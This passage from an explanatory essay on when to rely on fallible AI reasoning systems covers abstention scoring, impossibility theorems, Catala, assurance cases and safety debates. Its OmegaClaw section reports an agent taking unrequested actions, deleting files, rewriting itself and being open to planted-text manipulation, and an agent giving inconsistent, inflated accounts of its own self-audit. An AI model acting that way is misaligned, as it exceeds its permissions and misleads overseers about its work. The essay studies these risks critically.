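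Accurate probabilities aren't enough either. The engine that assigned every bird a probability of 0.95 was perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the penguins from the other birds. A threshold of 0.99 would stop it from answering about any of the 1,000 birds, and a threshold of 0.9 would let through all 50 mistakes about penguins.

With NARS, the user would have to apply the rule to a forecast such as the expectation. Even with entirely favourable evidence, the expectation exceeds 0.99 only when the confidence is above 0.98, which takes more than 49 observations (with k = 1). A conclusion deduced in one step from two premises at (1, 0.9) has an expectation of 0.905. Under this rule, NARS would therefore withhold most of what it derives from a few inputs. The user could at least use the frequency and confidence to decide what to do next, since collecting more evidence is more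 likely to help when the confidence is low than when plenty of evidence conflicts, as it did about Nixon.

Declining more often doesn't mean choosing better. Ravikumar rescored published results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for eight models from 2024. Here are four of them, with scores per 100 questions:

| Model | Questions attempted | Share of those right | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 2 |
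|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.8% | 47.0% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.6% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 44.5% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.0% | 22.8% | −13.6 | −32.9 |

When the penalty for an error is 2, Claude 3 Sonnet has the best score of the eight models because it attempted few questions. It was right on only 23% of the questions it attempted, while o1-preview was right on 47% of its own. A program that never answered would have scored 0 and beaten all eight, since a model scores above 0 only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above p*. Ravikumar therefore suggests publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that users can look up the score for the penalty that fits how serious an error is for them.

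An average can also hide which users the model declines to answer most often. Declining more medical questions in Swahili than in English is appropriate if the model knows less in Swahili, but not if the questions are equally easy in both languages. To tell these cases apart, Ravikumar recommends comparing accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty.

### When silence has a cost

These calculations all assign no penalty to not answering, so they are open to Wang's objection in *Types of inference systems* that doing nothing is often worse than acting on an imperfect answer.

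The threshold rule can account for the harm of not answering through S. Suppose a patient may have meningitis and the laboratory needs a day to confirm it. If a right answer still gains 1 and a wrong one loses 99, but a day without treatment loses 60, then p* is (−60 + 99)/100, or 0.39. The engine should now recommend a treatment that it would have withheld at the old threshold. If waiting is as harmful as a mistake, p* falls to 0 and any answer is better than none.

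When a system declines to answer, the user still has to decide what to do. Declining does little harm when a specialist can take over, but a lot in a remote clinic at night. The system usually has no information about which case applies, so the hospital has to set the threshold for answering, and may need different thresholds for day and night.

Two theoretical results concern systems of roughly the kind Wang objects to, which may decline to answer but must never be wrong.

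### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper that also appeared at the FORC conference in 2026, define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it answers each question correctly or not at all. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
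- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, but it has an everyday version. Suppose Alice never gives a wrong answer but may stay silent, and you ask her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she answers "yes", she is wrong, because she didn't answer "no". If she answers "no", she is wrong because she did. She has to stay silent, which makes "no" the right answer. Anyone else who assumes that Alice is never wrong can work this out and correctly answer "no", but Alice can't give that answer without making it wrong.

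Panigrahy and Sharan do the same with a program. The problem is to decide whether a given program always finishes, and the system, A, can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In the simplest case, A itself always finishes and never varies its answer. They write a program G that works as follows:

1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers "yes", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

A is wrong if it answers "yes", because G then runs forever, and wrong if it answers "no", because G then stops. An accurate A therefore has to answer "I don't know", after which G stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops. They have solved a problem that A can't, so A doesn't reason at human level.

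The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may never finish. In it, G receives a program and a record of A's run on that program. If the record is genuine and ends in "yes", G runs the program and returns the opposite of its output. If G received its own program and such a record, it would have to return the opposite of its own output, which is impossible. So no genuine record of A's run on G can end in "yes".

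Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through a network, and checking whether a program ever does something harmful. The network problem is finite, but A needs almost as many steps as the size of the network to establish that no route exists, while the proof for people who trust A stays short. Training a new system to recognize G doesn't remove the limit, because the new system has its own G.

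The people in this argument assume that A is accurate. They have proved only that G finishes if that assumption holds, and nothing in the argument prevents a machine from proving the same thing. If A has a hidden flaw and answers "yes", G runs forever and their conclusion that it finishes is false. The theorem therefore doesn't support John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older claim that people have mathematical insights no machine can have. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from that claim and mention the main objection to it, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

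### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, start from a different requirement, which they call consistent reasoning. If John is 178 cm tall and Lisa is 179 cm, a system should answer that Lisa is taller however someone words the question. Formally, the system must always produce an output, and if it is right on one description of a problem, it must be right on every equivalent description. A system that is allowed to abstain can also answer "I don't know" on the other descriptions.

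The troublesome descriptions are programs that compute a number to any requested precision. One program for the number 1 might produce 1.000… and another 0.999…, and both are legitimate descriptions.

One example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments and wants to finish as quickly as possible. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should take only the faster one, for two seconds. The same rule holds for any two rates, unless they are equal, in which case any split is equally good.

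A simplified case shows how consistency can lead to mistakes. Suppose both rates are a half, or one is slightly higher, and the system receives each rate as a program it can run to get more and more digits. Once it finds a difference, it can answer. As long as the digits agree, the rates may be equal or may differ further along. A system that always answers has to stop and choose eventually, and it may be wrong.

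Someone who has the system's code can exploit this by writing the two programs so that each runs a copy of the system on this same question. The programs produce matching digits until the copy chooses, then differ in whichever direction makes the choice wrong.

Paradoxically, a less flexible system could get all these problems right if each came in one fixed wording. It would recognize the equal-rates problem by its wording and give any split, since every split is correct. For every other problem, it would request digits of the rates until they differed. If the equal-rates problem came in an unfamiliar wording, the system would keep requesting digits forever.

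Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for several standard kinds of optimization problem, a system that always answers and accepts every equivalent description of a problem will fail on infinitely many cases, however much time and memory it has. Some problems were already known to have no general method of solution, but these do have one as long as the wording doesn't vary.

They also prove that no checker that always finishes can judge every one of the system's answers correctly, even when given a correct solution for comparison. A problem may have several correct solutions, so an answer that differs from the given one may still be right. Suppose the system recommends the first treatment and the checker is given the second as a correct answer. Both are right if the rates are equal; otherwise the system has made a mistake. The checker still has to find out whether the digits of the two rates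 ever differ. A randomized checker can't be right with a probability above a half on every input either.

Bastounis and colleagues sum this up by saying that such a system "cannot be 'almost sure'", which suggests more than they prove. They prove that no checker can do better than chance on every possible input, including inputs written to defeat it. A checker could still correctly judge 99% of the answers that a hospital receives.

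A system may also be right without being able to prove it. If the standard axioms of mathematics are sound in a certain technical sense, at least one problem can be described in such a way that the system's answer is correct but cannot be proved from those axioms.

The proposed solution is a system with a time limit. In the simplified case, it compares the digits of the rates until it finds a difference or runs out of time. If it finds a difference, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with enough time it solves every problem in which the rates differ. When the rates are equal, it always answers "I don't know", even though any split would have been right.

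The system needs the limit because no program can recognize the equal-rates problem in every wording. Bastounis and colleagues use the term "I don't know" function for the division between questions that a system eventually answers and questions that it never answers. Until the system answers, users can't tell which side a question is on, because a longer run might produce an answer. Users of OSCAR likewise can't tell whether the program has reached its final conclusion.

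### How far the two results reach

Both results use a standard that a system would fail by making one mistake in a billion answers, and both rely on questions built from the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that programs that call the system may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. That is plausible, but a program that calls the system to do the opposite of what it predicts would still be unusual.

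The questions that a consistent reasoner fails on are long. Written in MATLAB, one contains the system's own code plus up to about 3,300 characters. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to include only the part of the code that does arithmetic, but it isn't obvious which part of an LLM that would be. They also argue that a human-level system has to accept questions of any length, because a person could scroll to the end of a very long row of digits and read the last one. But a person can do that by skipping the other digits, which wouldn't work with a long program.

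ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each solved one version of the treatment problem and failed on another. These are ordinary mistakes on a handful of examples, and they could happen even if the theorem were false. Ravikumar uses the theorem to argue for tests that reward abstention, but doesn't apply it directly to LLMs, because it concerns formally consistent systems and Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are formally consistent.

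The results matter much less if a user can tolerate occasional errors. A could wrongly answer "yes" about G and still be right about 999 programs in 1,000. The short proof used by people who trusted A would no longer hold, because it depended on A never being wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version for a looser standard they call calibration, but this standard is stricter than the calibration a hospital would measure. For each program, if A answers "finishes" with probability p, the program's probability of finishing must be within 0.25 of p. For any A that meets this standard and always finishes running, there is a program that finishes at least 99% of the time but on which A always abstains. Ordinary calibration averages over many cases, so it allows a system to be completely wrong about a few of them, as the bird engine was about penguins.

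Both theorems also concern questions whose answers the input determines, such as whether G finishes or whether the two rates are equal, and the difficulty is working out the answer. By contrast, an engine given only the facts that Tweety is a bird and that nine in ten birds fly cannot work out that he is a penguin, however long it computes. A system that must never be wrong about questions like this would have to decline to answer almost everything outside logic and mathematics, and showing this does not require a self-referential program.

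The threshold rule tolerates errors, so it is more useful here, but missing evidence undermines it too, as the penguins showed. A user can partly make up for this by having the engine stop for reasons other than a low number. The engine could decline to answer when its answer changes with the order of the reports, as the ferry forecast did when the notice arrived first. The heart-failure program could stop at the line "no evidence of pregnancy" and prompt the doctor to say whether anyone has checked, but only because someone thought of pregnancy when writing the rules.

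## Deciding whether to rely on the system

After running these checks, a user knows roughly what the engine gets right, where it fails, and what nobody has been able to test. The user can then restrict the questions it receives, limit what it may do, have a person review its conclusions, or decline to use it. Most deployments combine several of these restrictions.

### The options

The engine was right about all 950 ordinary birds and wrong about all 50 penguins, so its record becomes perfect if the keepers stop asking it about penguins. Narrowing a system's use in this way takes little effort and can remove errors entirely, but only if the failures have something in common that a person can recognize in advance. The keepers can recognize penguins, but if the engine also gets kiwis wrong and the test contained none, they would not know to exclude them.

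Limiting what the engine may do reduces the damage its errors cause, though it doesn't remove the errors. The keepers might let it decide whether a cage gets a lid but never whether to release a bird from a balcony. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a strict version for LLM agents. A single component with access to the whole state of the system approves, rejects or escalates every proposed change, and nothing else in the system can approve one.

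Sending proposals through one point also puts them in order. Suppose an account holds $100 and an agent proposes two payments of $80. Two separate checkers might approve both, because each is acceptable alone. A single checker approves the first, which leaves $20, and then rejects the second. The paper uses fixed rules for this component but notes that another design could use an LLM as the judge. Fixed rules are easier to test, while an LLM could handle proposals that nobody wrote a rule for but would itself be hard to check.

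Human review can catch mistakes that no rule describes. If a keeper notices 80% of the engine's errors, 10 wrong answers remain instead of 50. But the keeper has to read all 1,000 answers, and people pay less attention when a machine is usually right. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while people whose aid failed to report the same events responded correctly to only 59%. Keepers will do better if they judge the bird themselves before they see the engine's answer, but then the engine saves them very little work.

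Declining to use the system is the right choice when a mistake can't be undone, when the failures follow no recognizable pattern, or when nobody will find out which answers were wrong. The case against declining depends on the alternative. For example, a hospital that rejects a system with a 5% error rate and relies instead on staff with an 8% error rate has probably made its patients worse off, unless the system's mistakes are more dangerous.

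### Narrowing to tax law

Tax law consists largely of general rules with exceptions, so it needs the same kind of reasoning as the Tweety example. Narrowing also works in this domain. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for the parts of the law that are calculations, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions. Errors in this kind of software hurt people. The paper cites an incorrect implementation of the US Covid relief payments, which left nearly one million Americans with the wrong amount or nothing.

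Their main example is the US rule on profits from selling a home. If you have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the last five years, you can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from your taxable income. Later paragraphs of the law change this limit. A married couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if they meet three conditions. If they don't, their limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if unmarried. A seller who has already used the exclusion for another home in the past two years cannot exclude anything.

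Here is what these paragraphs imply for a home sold at a profit of $400,000, assuming that the sellers meet the ownership and residence conditions:

| Sellers | Limit | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| One unmarried seller | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple filing jointly, all conditions met | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple filing jointly, one of whom used the exclusion 18 months ago | $250,000 + $0 | $150,000 |
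| One unmarried seller who used the exclusion 18 months ago | $0 | $400,000 |

A reader who stopped after the first exception would get the third row wrong. Merigoux and colleagues point out that you have to process the whole text, because a limitation can appear long after the rule it limits.

Catala represents such rules with prioritized default logic, which adds an order of precedence to Reiter's defaults. At its core, each rule has the form

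⟨ exceptions | condition :- value ⟩

For the limit on the exclusion, the value is $250,000, the condition is always true, and the larger limit for couples is an exception. The program finds the limit as follows:

1. It evaluates every exception.
2. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's value.
3. If none applies, it checks the condition of the general rule and uses the general value if the condition holds.
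4. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.

A programmer specifies that one exception overrides another by making it an exception to the other. Some pairs of exceptions may have no ranking. Suppose a later law gave every seller over 65 a limit of $300,000 and didn't mention couples. A couple over 65 would trigger both exceptions. Default logic without priorities would produce two extensions, as it does for Nixon. Catala doesn't select either limit, so somebody with legal authority has to decide which one applies.

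The program reports the conflict only when it processes such a couple's case. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that can look for conflicts sooner, using concolic execution. The tool runs a program on one made-up case, records the conditions that determined which path the program took, and then uses a solver to find a case that would take a different path. When a path ends in a conflict, the lawyers have a concrete example to discuss before a real couple applies.

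Merigoux and colleagues also proved the core steps of the compiler correct, using F\*, a language whose software checks proofs. These steps turn defaults and exceptions into ordinary functions, which the compiler can translate into languages such as C or Python. The proof shows that the core steps don't change what a rule computes. It doesn't cover someone typing $205,000 for $250,000, or misreading the statute. To catch those mistakes, a lawyer and a programmer can compare the Catala code with the statute line by line, because each piece of code sits beside the paragraph it implements, in a notation designed with lawyers.

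Translating the French rules on family benefits this way uncovered a bug in the official implementation, which is good evidence that the method catches real errors. A brief search found no confirmation that any government currently calculates taxes or benefits with Catala. An agency could still get much of the value by running it alongside the existing program and investigating every difference in their results.

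### Why this doesn't work for birds

Only a legislature or a court can create an exception to a tax rule, so the list of exceptions is finite at any moment and somebody can read all of it, even if it is long and badly organized. But penguins were flightless before anyone wrote a rule that birds fly, and no authority can make a list of flightless birds complete by publishing it.

The law also specifies which facts matter. The taxpayer states whether there was another sale in the past two years, and anything the statute doesn't mention is irrelevant to the calculation. If a box on the form is blank, the tax office can send it back. A doctor has no such list of relevant facts, and a gap in a patient's file is easy to miss.

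Even tax law requires some judgment. If a seller divided the year between two houses, someone has to decide which was the principal residence. Merigoux and colleagues leave such questions out of Catala's domain, so a person has to answer them before Catala can be applied. They describe the general classification of real situations as perhaps the greatest challenge for a computer scientist.

Catala is therefore not a non-axiomatic reasoner in Wang's sense. It takes the statute and the taxpayer's facts as given, and evidence from past tax returns doesn't change its rules. Narrowing works here partly because the system doesn't need to learn, since a person edits the code when the law changes.

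### OmegaClaw: an LLM in charge of the logic

OmegaClaw, released in 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is a framework for building agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own. Patrick Hammer, who also built ONA, wrote the first version, and the SingularityNET Foundation, where Goertzel works, develops it. *OmegaClaw Core*, ASI Alliance's public code and introduction for the project, describes a core of about 200 lines that combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning.

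According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the project's partner Fetch.ai, the agent delegates reasoning to two engines, one for NAL and one for PLN, and an LLM directs both. By default, the agent runs for up to 50 turns after each message from a person. It then sleeps, waking every ten minutes for another turn.

Neither document specifies who sets the frequency and confidence of the premises. If the LLM sets them, the engine's conclusions depend on the LLM's guesses. Suppose the agent is investigating a possible break-in, and the LLM enters "accounts that log in at 3 a.m. are compromised" at (0.9, 0.9) and "this account logged in at 3 a.m." at (1, 0.9). Applying NAL's deduction rule gives "this account is compromised" at (0.9, 0.729). If the LLM had entered 0.5 for the first frequency, the result would have been (0.5, 0.405). Both derivations are valid,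 so to choose between them, a reader has to know what proportion of such accounts are really compromised, which could be low if the company has a night shift.

*Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) is more explicit about a similar design, in which a formal reasoner gets the truth value of each basic statement from an LLM judge. The reasoner uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, so it can continue when the LLM's answers contradict each other. "Sound and complete" describes the reasoning from those truth values. If the LLM is consistently wrong about a statement, the reasoner has no contradiction to detect.

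OmegaClaw's developers make large claims for it. ASI Alliance promises "auditable proof trails" in its introduction to the system, and Goertzel writes in *DeAI After Mythos* that it can turn suspected software flaws into calibrated and explainable judgments. In his examples, the agent keeps competing hypotheses separate, such as a dishonest employee and a stolen password, and looks for the evidence that would best distinguish them. This is a sensible way to investigate, and a saved derivation would let someone see where the reasoning went wrong. But showing that the agent's judgments are calibrated requires comparing them with outcomes, and Goertzel reports no such comparison.

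In the disclaimer in its introduction, ASI Alliance warns that OmegaClaw may take actions its user neither requested nor expected, run operating-system commands, delete files, and change its own skills, memory and operating logic as it runs. Text planted in a web page or message could manipulate it. ASI Alliance strongly advises users to run the agent in an isolated environment with the minimum permissions it needs. The partner's guide says that anyone who joins an unattended chat channel gets full access to the agent and to its permissions on the owner's machine.

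Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* gives the most detailed public account of the agent checking itself. Hammer had asked an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick to audit seven of its beliefs about itself. The agent reported that its audit found nothing wrong and that a colleague then showed several of the beliefs to be inflated. In one message it said five were inflated, and in another it said two. It explained that each belief looked fine in its own context, and that the contradictions appeared only when someone compared contexts.

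Goertzel concludes from this that audits have to be scheduled, random or external, because an agent that doesn't notice a contradiction won't start an audit to look for it. This is good advice for any system, but the post is weaker as evidence about OmegaClaw. According to its subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself, but in its last message on the subject the agent wrote that the new audits "aren't running in my continuous loop". The figures also come from the agent, whose self-knowledge was in question.

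No independent evaluation of OmegaClaw seems to be available. For now, a cautious user would follow the disclaimer's advice, let the agent read files but not change them, and treat its conclusions as leads for a person to check. A user who lets the agent modify itself can expect earlier test results to go out of date.

### An argument that the system is fit for use

A hospital that decides to use an engine should be able to explain why. In aviation, nuclear power and railways, developers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter version, Assurance 2.0, in 2020. It requires developers to search for defeaters, record them in the case, and show how they answered each one.

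Here is a small constructed case for an engine that suggests antibiotics:

- Main claim: the engine is fit to suggest antibiotics for adults with urinary infections, with a doctor approving each suggestion.
  - Claim A: it makes a dangerous suggestion in fewer than 1% of such cases. Evidence: none in 300 past cases.
  - Claim B: next year's patients will be like those 300. Evidence: the same wards and similar ages.
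  - Claim C: the doctors will catch most of the dangerous suggestions that remain. Evidence: a trial in which they caught 18 of 20 planted errors.

The hospital accepts the case and switches the engine on. A month later, a resistant strain of bacteria reaches the city. Nothing about the 300 past cases has changed, but they no longer show much about next year's patients. This is an undercutting defeater for claim B, and the hospital switches the engine off. Then the laboratory finds that the new strain responds to all the drugs the engine suggests. This finding defeats the defeater, so the hospital can accept the main claim again.

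A dangerous suggestion in the next case would instead count directly against claim A. With one failure in 301 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%, so the evidence would no longer support the claim.

The argument for trusting the engine is thus as defeasible as the engine's own conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer each step of such an argument to be deductive, with any doubt stated as a separate claim that somebody has to support. "The engine was safe in 300 cases, so it will be safe next year" becomes a valid argument once claim B is added, and readers can then see that B is the claim to question. They also ask for indefeasibility, which means the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. By that standard, the hospital's case was too weak from the start if anyone could have predicted the resistant strain.

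In practice, indefeasibility requires a thorough search for defeaters and a judgment about when to stop, because nobody could establish that no defeater exists for a claim about bacteria. In 2024, a team that included both authors translated assurance cases into rules for s(CASP), so that software could look for gaps and unanswered defeaters. The engine that searched for evidence of angioedema can therefore also check the argument for relying on such an engine. It will find recorded defeaters that nobody has answered, but it won't discover new ones, such as a new strain of bacteria.

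### Who checks the argument?

If the case for trusting the engine can be wrong, someone should check it, and that check could be checked in turn. This regress often doesn't rule out relying on the engine, because a reviewer can be useful without being infallible. The hospital can stop when the mistakes another review is likely to prevent don't justify doing it. People rely on aircraft and medicines in the same way.

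The regress does harm when the checks share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of unfit engines have a kind of fault that no reviewer thinks to look for, and that each review independently catches 90% of the rest. One review misses 14.5% of unfit engines, two miss about 6%, and three miss about 5.1%, but adding more reviews can't bring the figure below 5%. A different kind of check might, such as a trial on new patients or a review by someone from another field. If the same LLM writes the assurance case, looks for defeaters and approves the result, the share of unfit engines that every check misses could be far larger.

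A case can have a formal structure and still fail, as the loss of a British military aircraft shows. The aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. Seriously searching for defeaters partly remedies this attitude, but a team that has already decided the system is safe may list only the defeaters it knows how to answer.

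### Whether anyone can guarantee safety

An assurance case supports a decision but does not guarantee that it is right. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang argued that a guarantee is impossible for the kind of system he builds. He was debating Luke Muehlhauser, who was then director of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Muehlhauser wanted researchers to work out how to make advanced AI safe before they worked out how to build it. One proposal was to give a system carefully designed goals before it became too capable to control. Wang gave three reasons why this could not guarantee safety:

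1. An adaptive system derives new goals from its beliefs. The beliefs depend on experience, so the derived goals may conflict with the original ones, and the designer can't control everything the system will experience.
2. People don't agree on what the goals should be.
3. Even with agreed goals that never change, a system can do damage "because of its ignorance in a novel situation".

Wang compared the task to raising a child: parents can educate a child well, but they can't choose to have one who will never commit a crime. He thought proofs would not help, because only theorems within logic or mathematics can be proved, and "this system is safe" is a claim about the world.

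Muehlhauser replied that a system may change its intermediate goals while keeping its final ones. He cited Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. If we know the final goals of a very capable system, we can predict that it will achieve them, even if we can't predict how. He accepted that "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably good for humanity, looked impossible at the time, but thought problems often look that way before someone has the key insight. He also thought some of the work, such as finding out what people want, could start before anyone knew how to build such a system.

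His reply addresses the first of Wang's reasons and partly addresses the second, but it doesn't answer the third. An engine whose only goal is Tweety's welfare will still drop him from the balcony if it believes he can fly. Muehlhauser's prediction becomes reliable only as the system gains knowledge and resources, and Wang starts from the assumption that these are never sufficient.

Wang's argument doesn't support his conclusion that nobody had grounds to ask others to slow down for the sake of safety. As a reader objected in the comments, if no one can guarantee that a system is safe, that might equally be a reason for more caution. The two men stopped after two weeks without agreeing.

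In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A constructed example shows what such a proof can do. A system gives a patient the same dose of a drug every 12 hours, and the specification is that the body must never contain more than 100 mg. According to the world model, the body clears at least half the drug between doses. If a share r of the drug remains at the next dose, a repeated dose d can build up to at most

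d / (1 − r)

With d = 50 mg and r at most 0.5, the total never exceeds 100 mg. This is proven for every patient who fits the model, including those nobody has tested.

Suppose a patient has failing kidneys and takes 36 hours to clear half the drug. About 79% remains after 12 hours, so the amount in the body passes 100 mg with the third dose and levels off at around 242 mg. The proof is still valid, but its model of how fast the drug clears is wrong for this patient.

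Critics such as Andrew Dickson, who wrote in 2024 about the limits of formal verification for AI safety, regard this as the central difficulty. We can at least list the main quantities for a drug, but nobody has a comparably good model of a hospital, let alone a society, and much of the input such a model would need can't be measured precisely.

Proponents want the model to represent its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, and don't claim that it will be perfect. The dosing model could allow for patients who take up to 36 hours to clear half the drug. The proof would then require a dose of about 20 mg, but a patient who clears half in 12 hours would never have more than 40 mg in the body, which may be too little to work. If the model also allowed for patients who don't clear the drug at all, no repeated dose would be safe, so a system with a cautious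 enough model would again do nothing.

Monitoring works better in this case. The original model implies that the body contains at most 75 mg just after the second dose. A blood test on the patient with failing kidneys would indicate about 90 mg. That contradicts the model while the total is still below the limit, so the system could stop before the third dose. Monitoring works here because the hospital measures something that reveals the error before the patient is harmed. It would give no such warning of a fatal allergy to the first dose.

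By 2026, some people building with formal methods were making narrower claims. Goertzel, who hopes to see proofs in his own projects, writes in *DeAI After Mythos* that what can meaningfully be proved about complex software is "bounded properties of a defined trusted computing base under stated assumptions". The trusted computing base is the part of a system on which its security depends. He points out that commercial systems often fail outside it, for example in key handling or connections to other software. His post responds to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic reported had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. When bugs are easier to find, the unproved parts become more dangerous, because an attacker can search for gaps between the formal model and the real system instead of waiting for one to appear by chance.

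Ren's proofs are bounded in the same way, by the tables and the rules for reading them. A limited proof is also realistic for the component that approves, rejects or escalates an agent's proposals, and this partly answers Wang. He told Muehlhauser that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety, but only by making the system an ordinary, unintelligent computer. A hospital could let the engine keep learning and keep unchanged only the component that its orders have to pass through. It could then prove that no dose above 50 mg gets out, whatever the engine has learned, although 50 mg would still be too much for the patient whose kidneys are failing.
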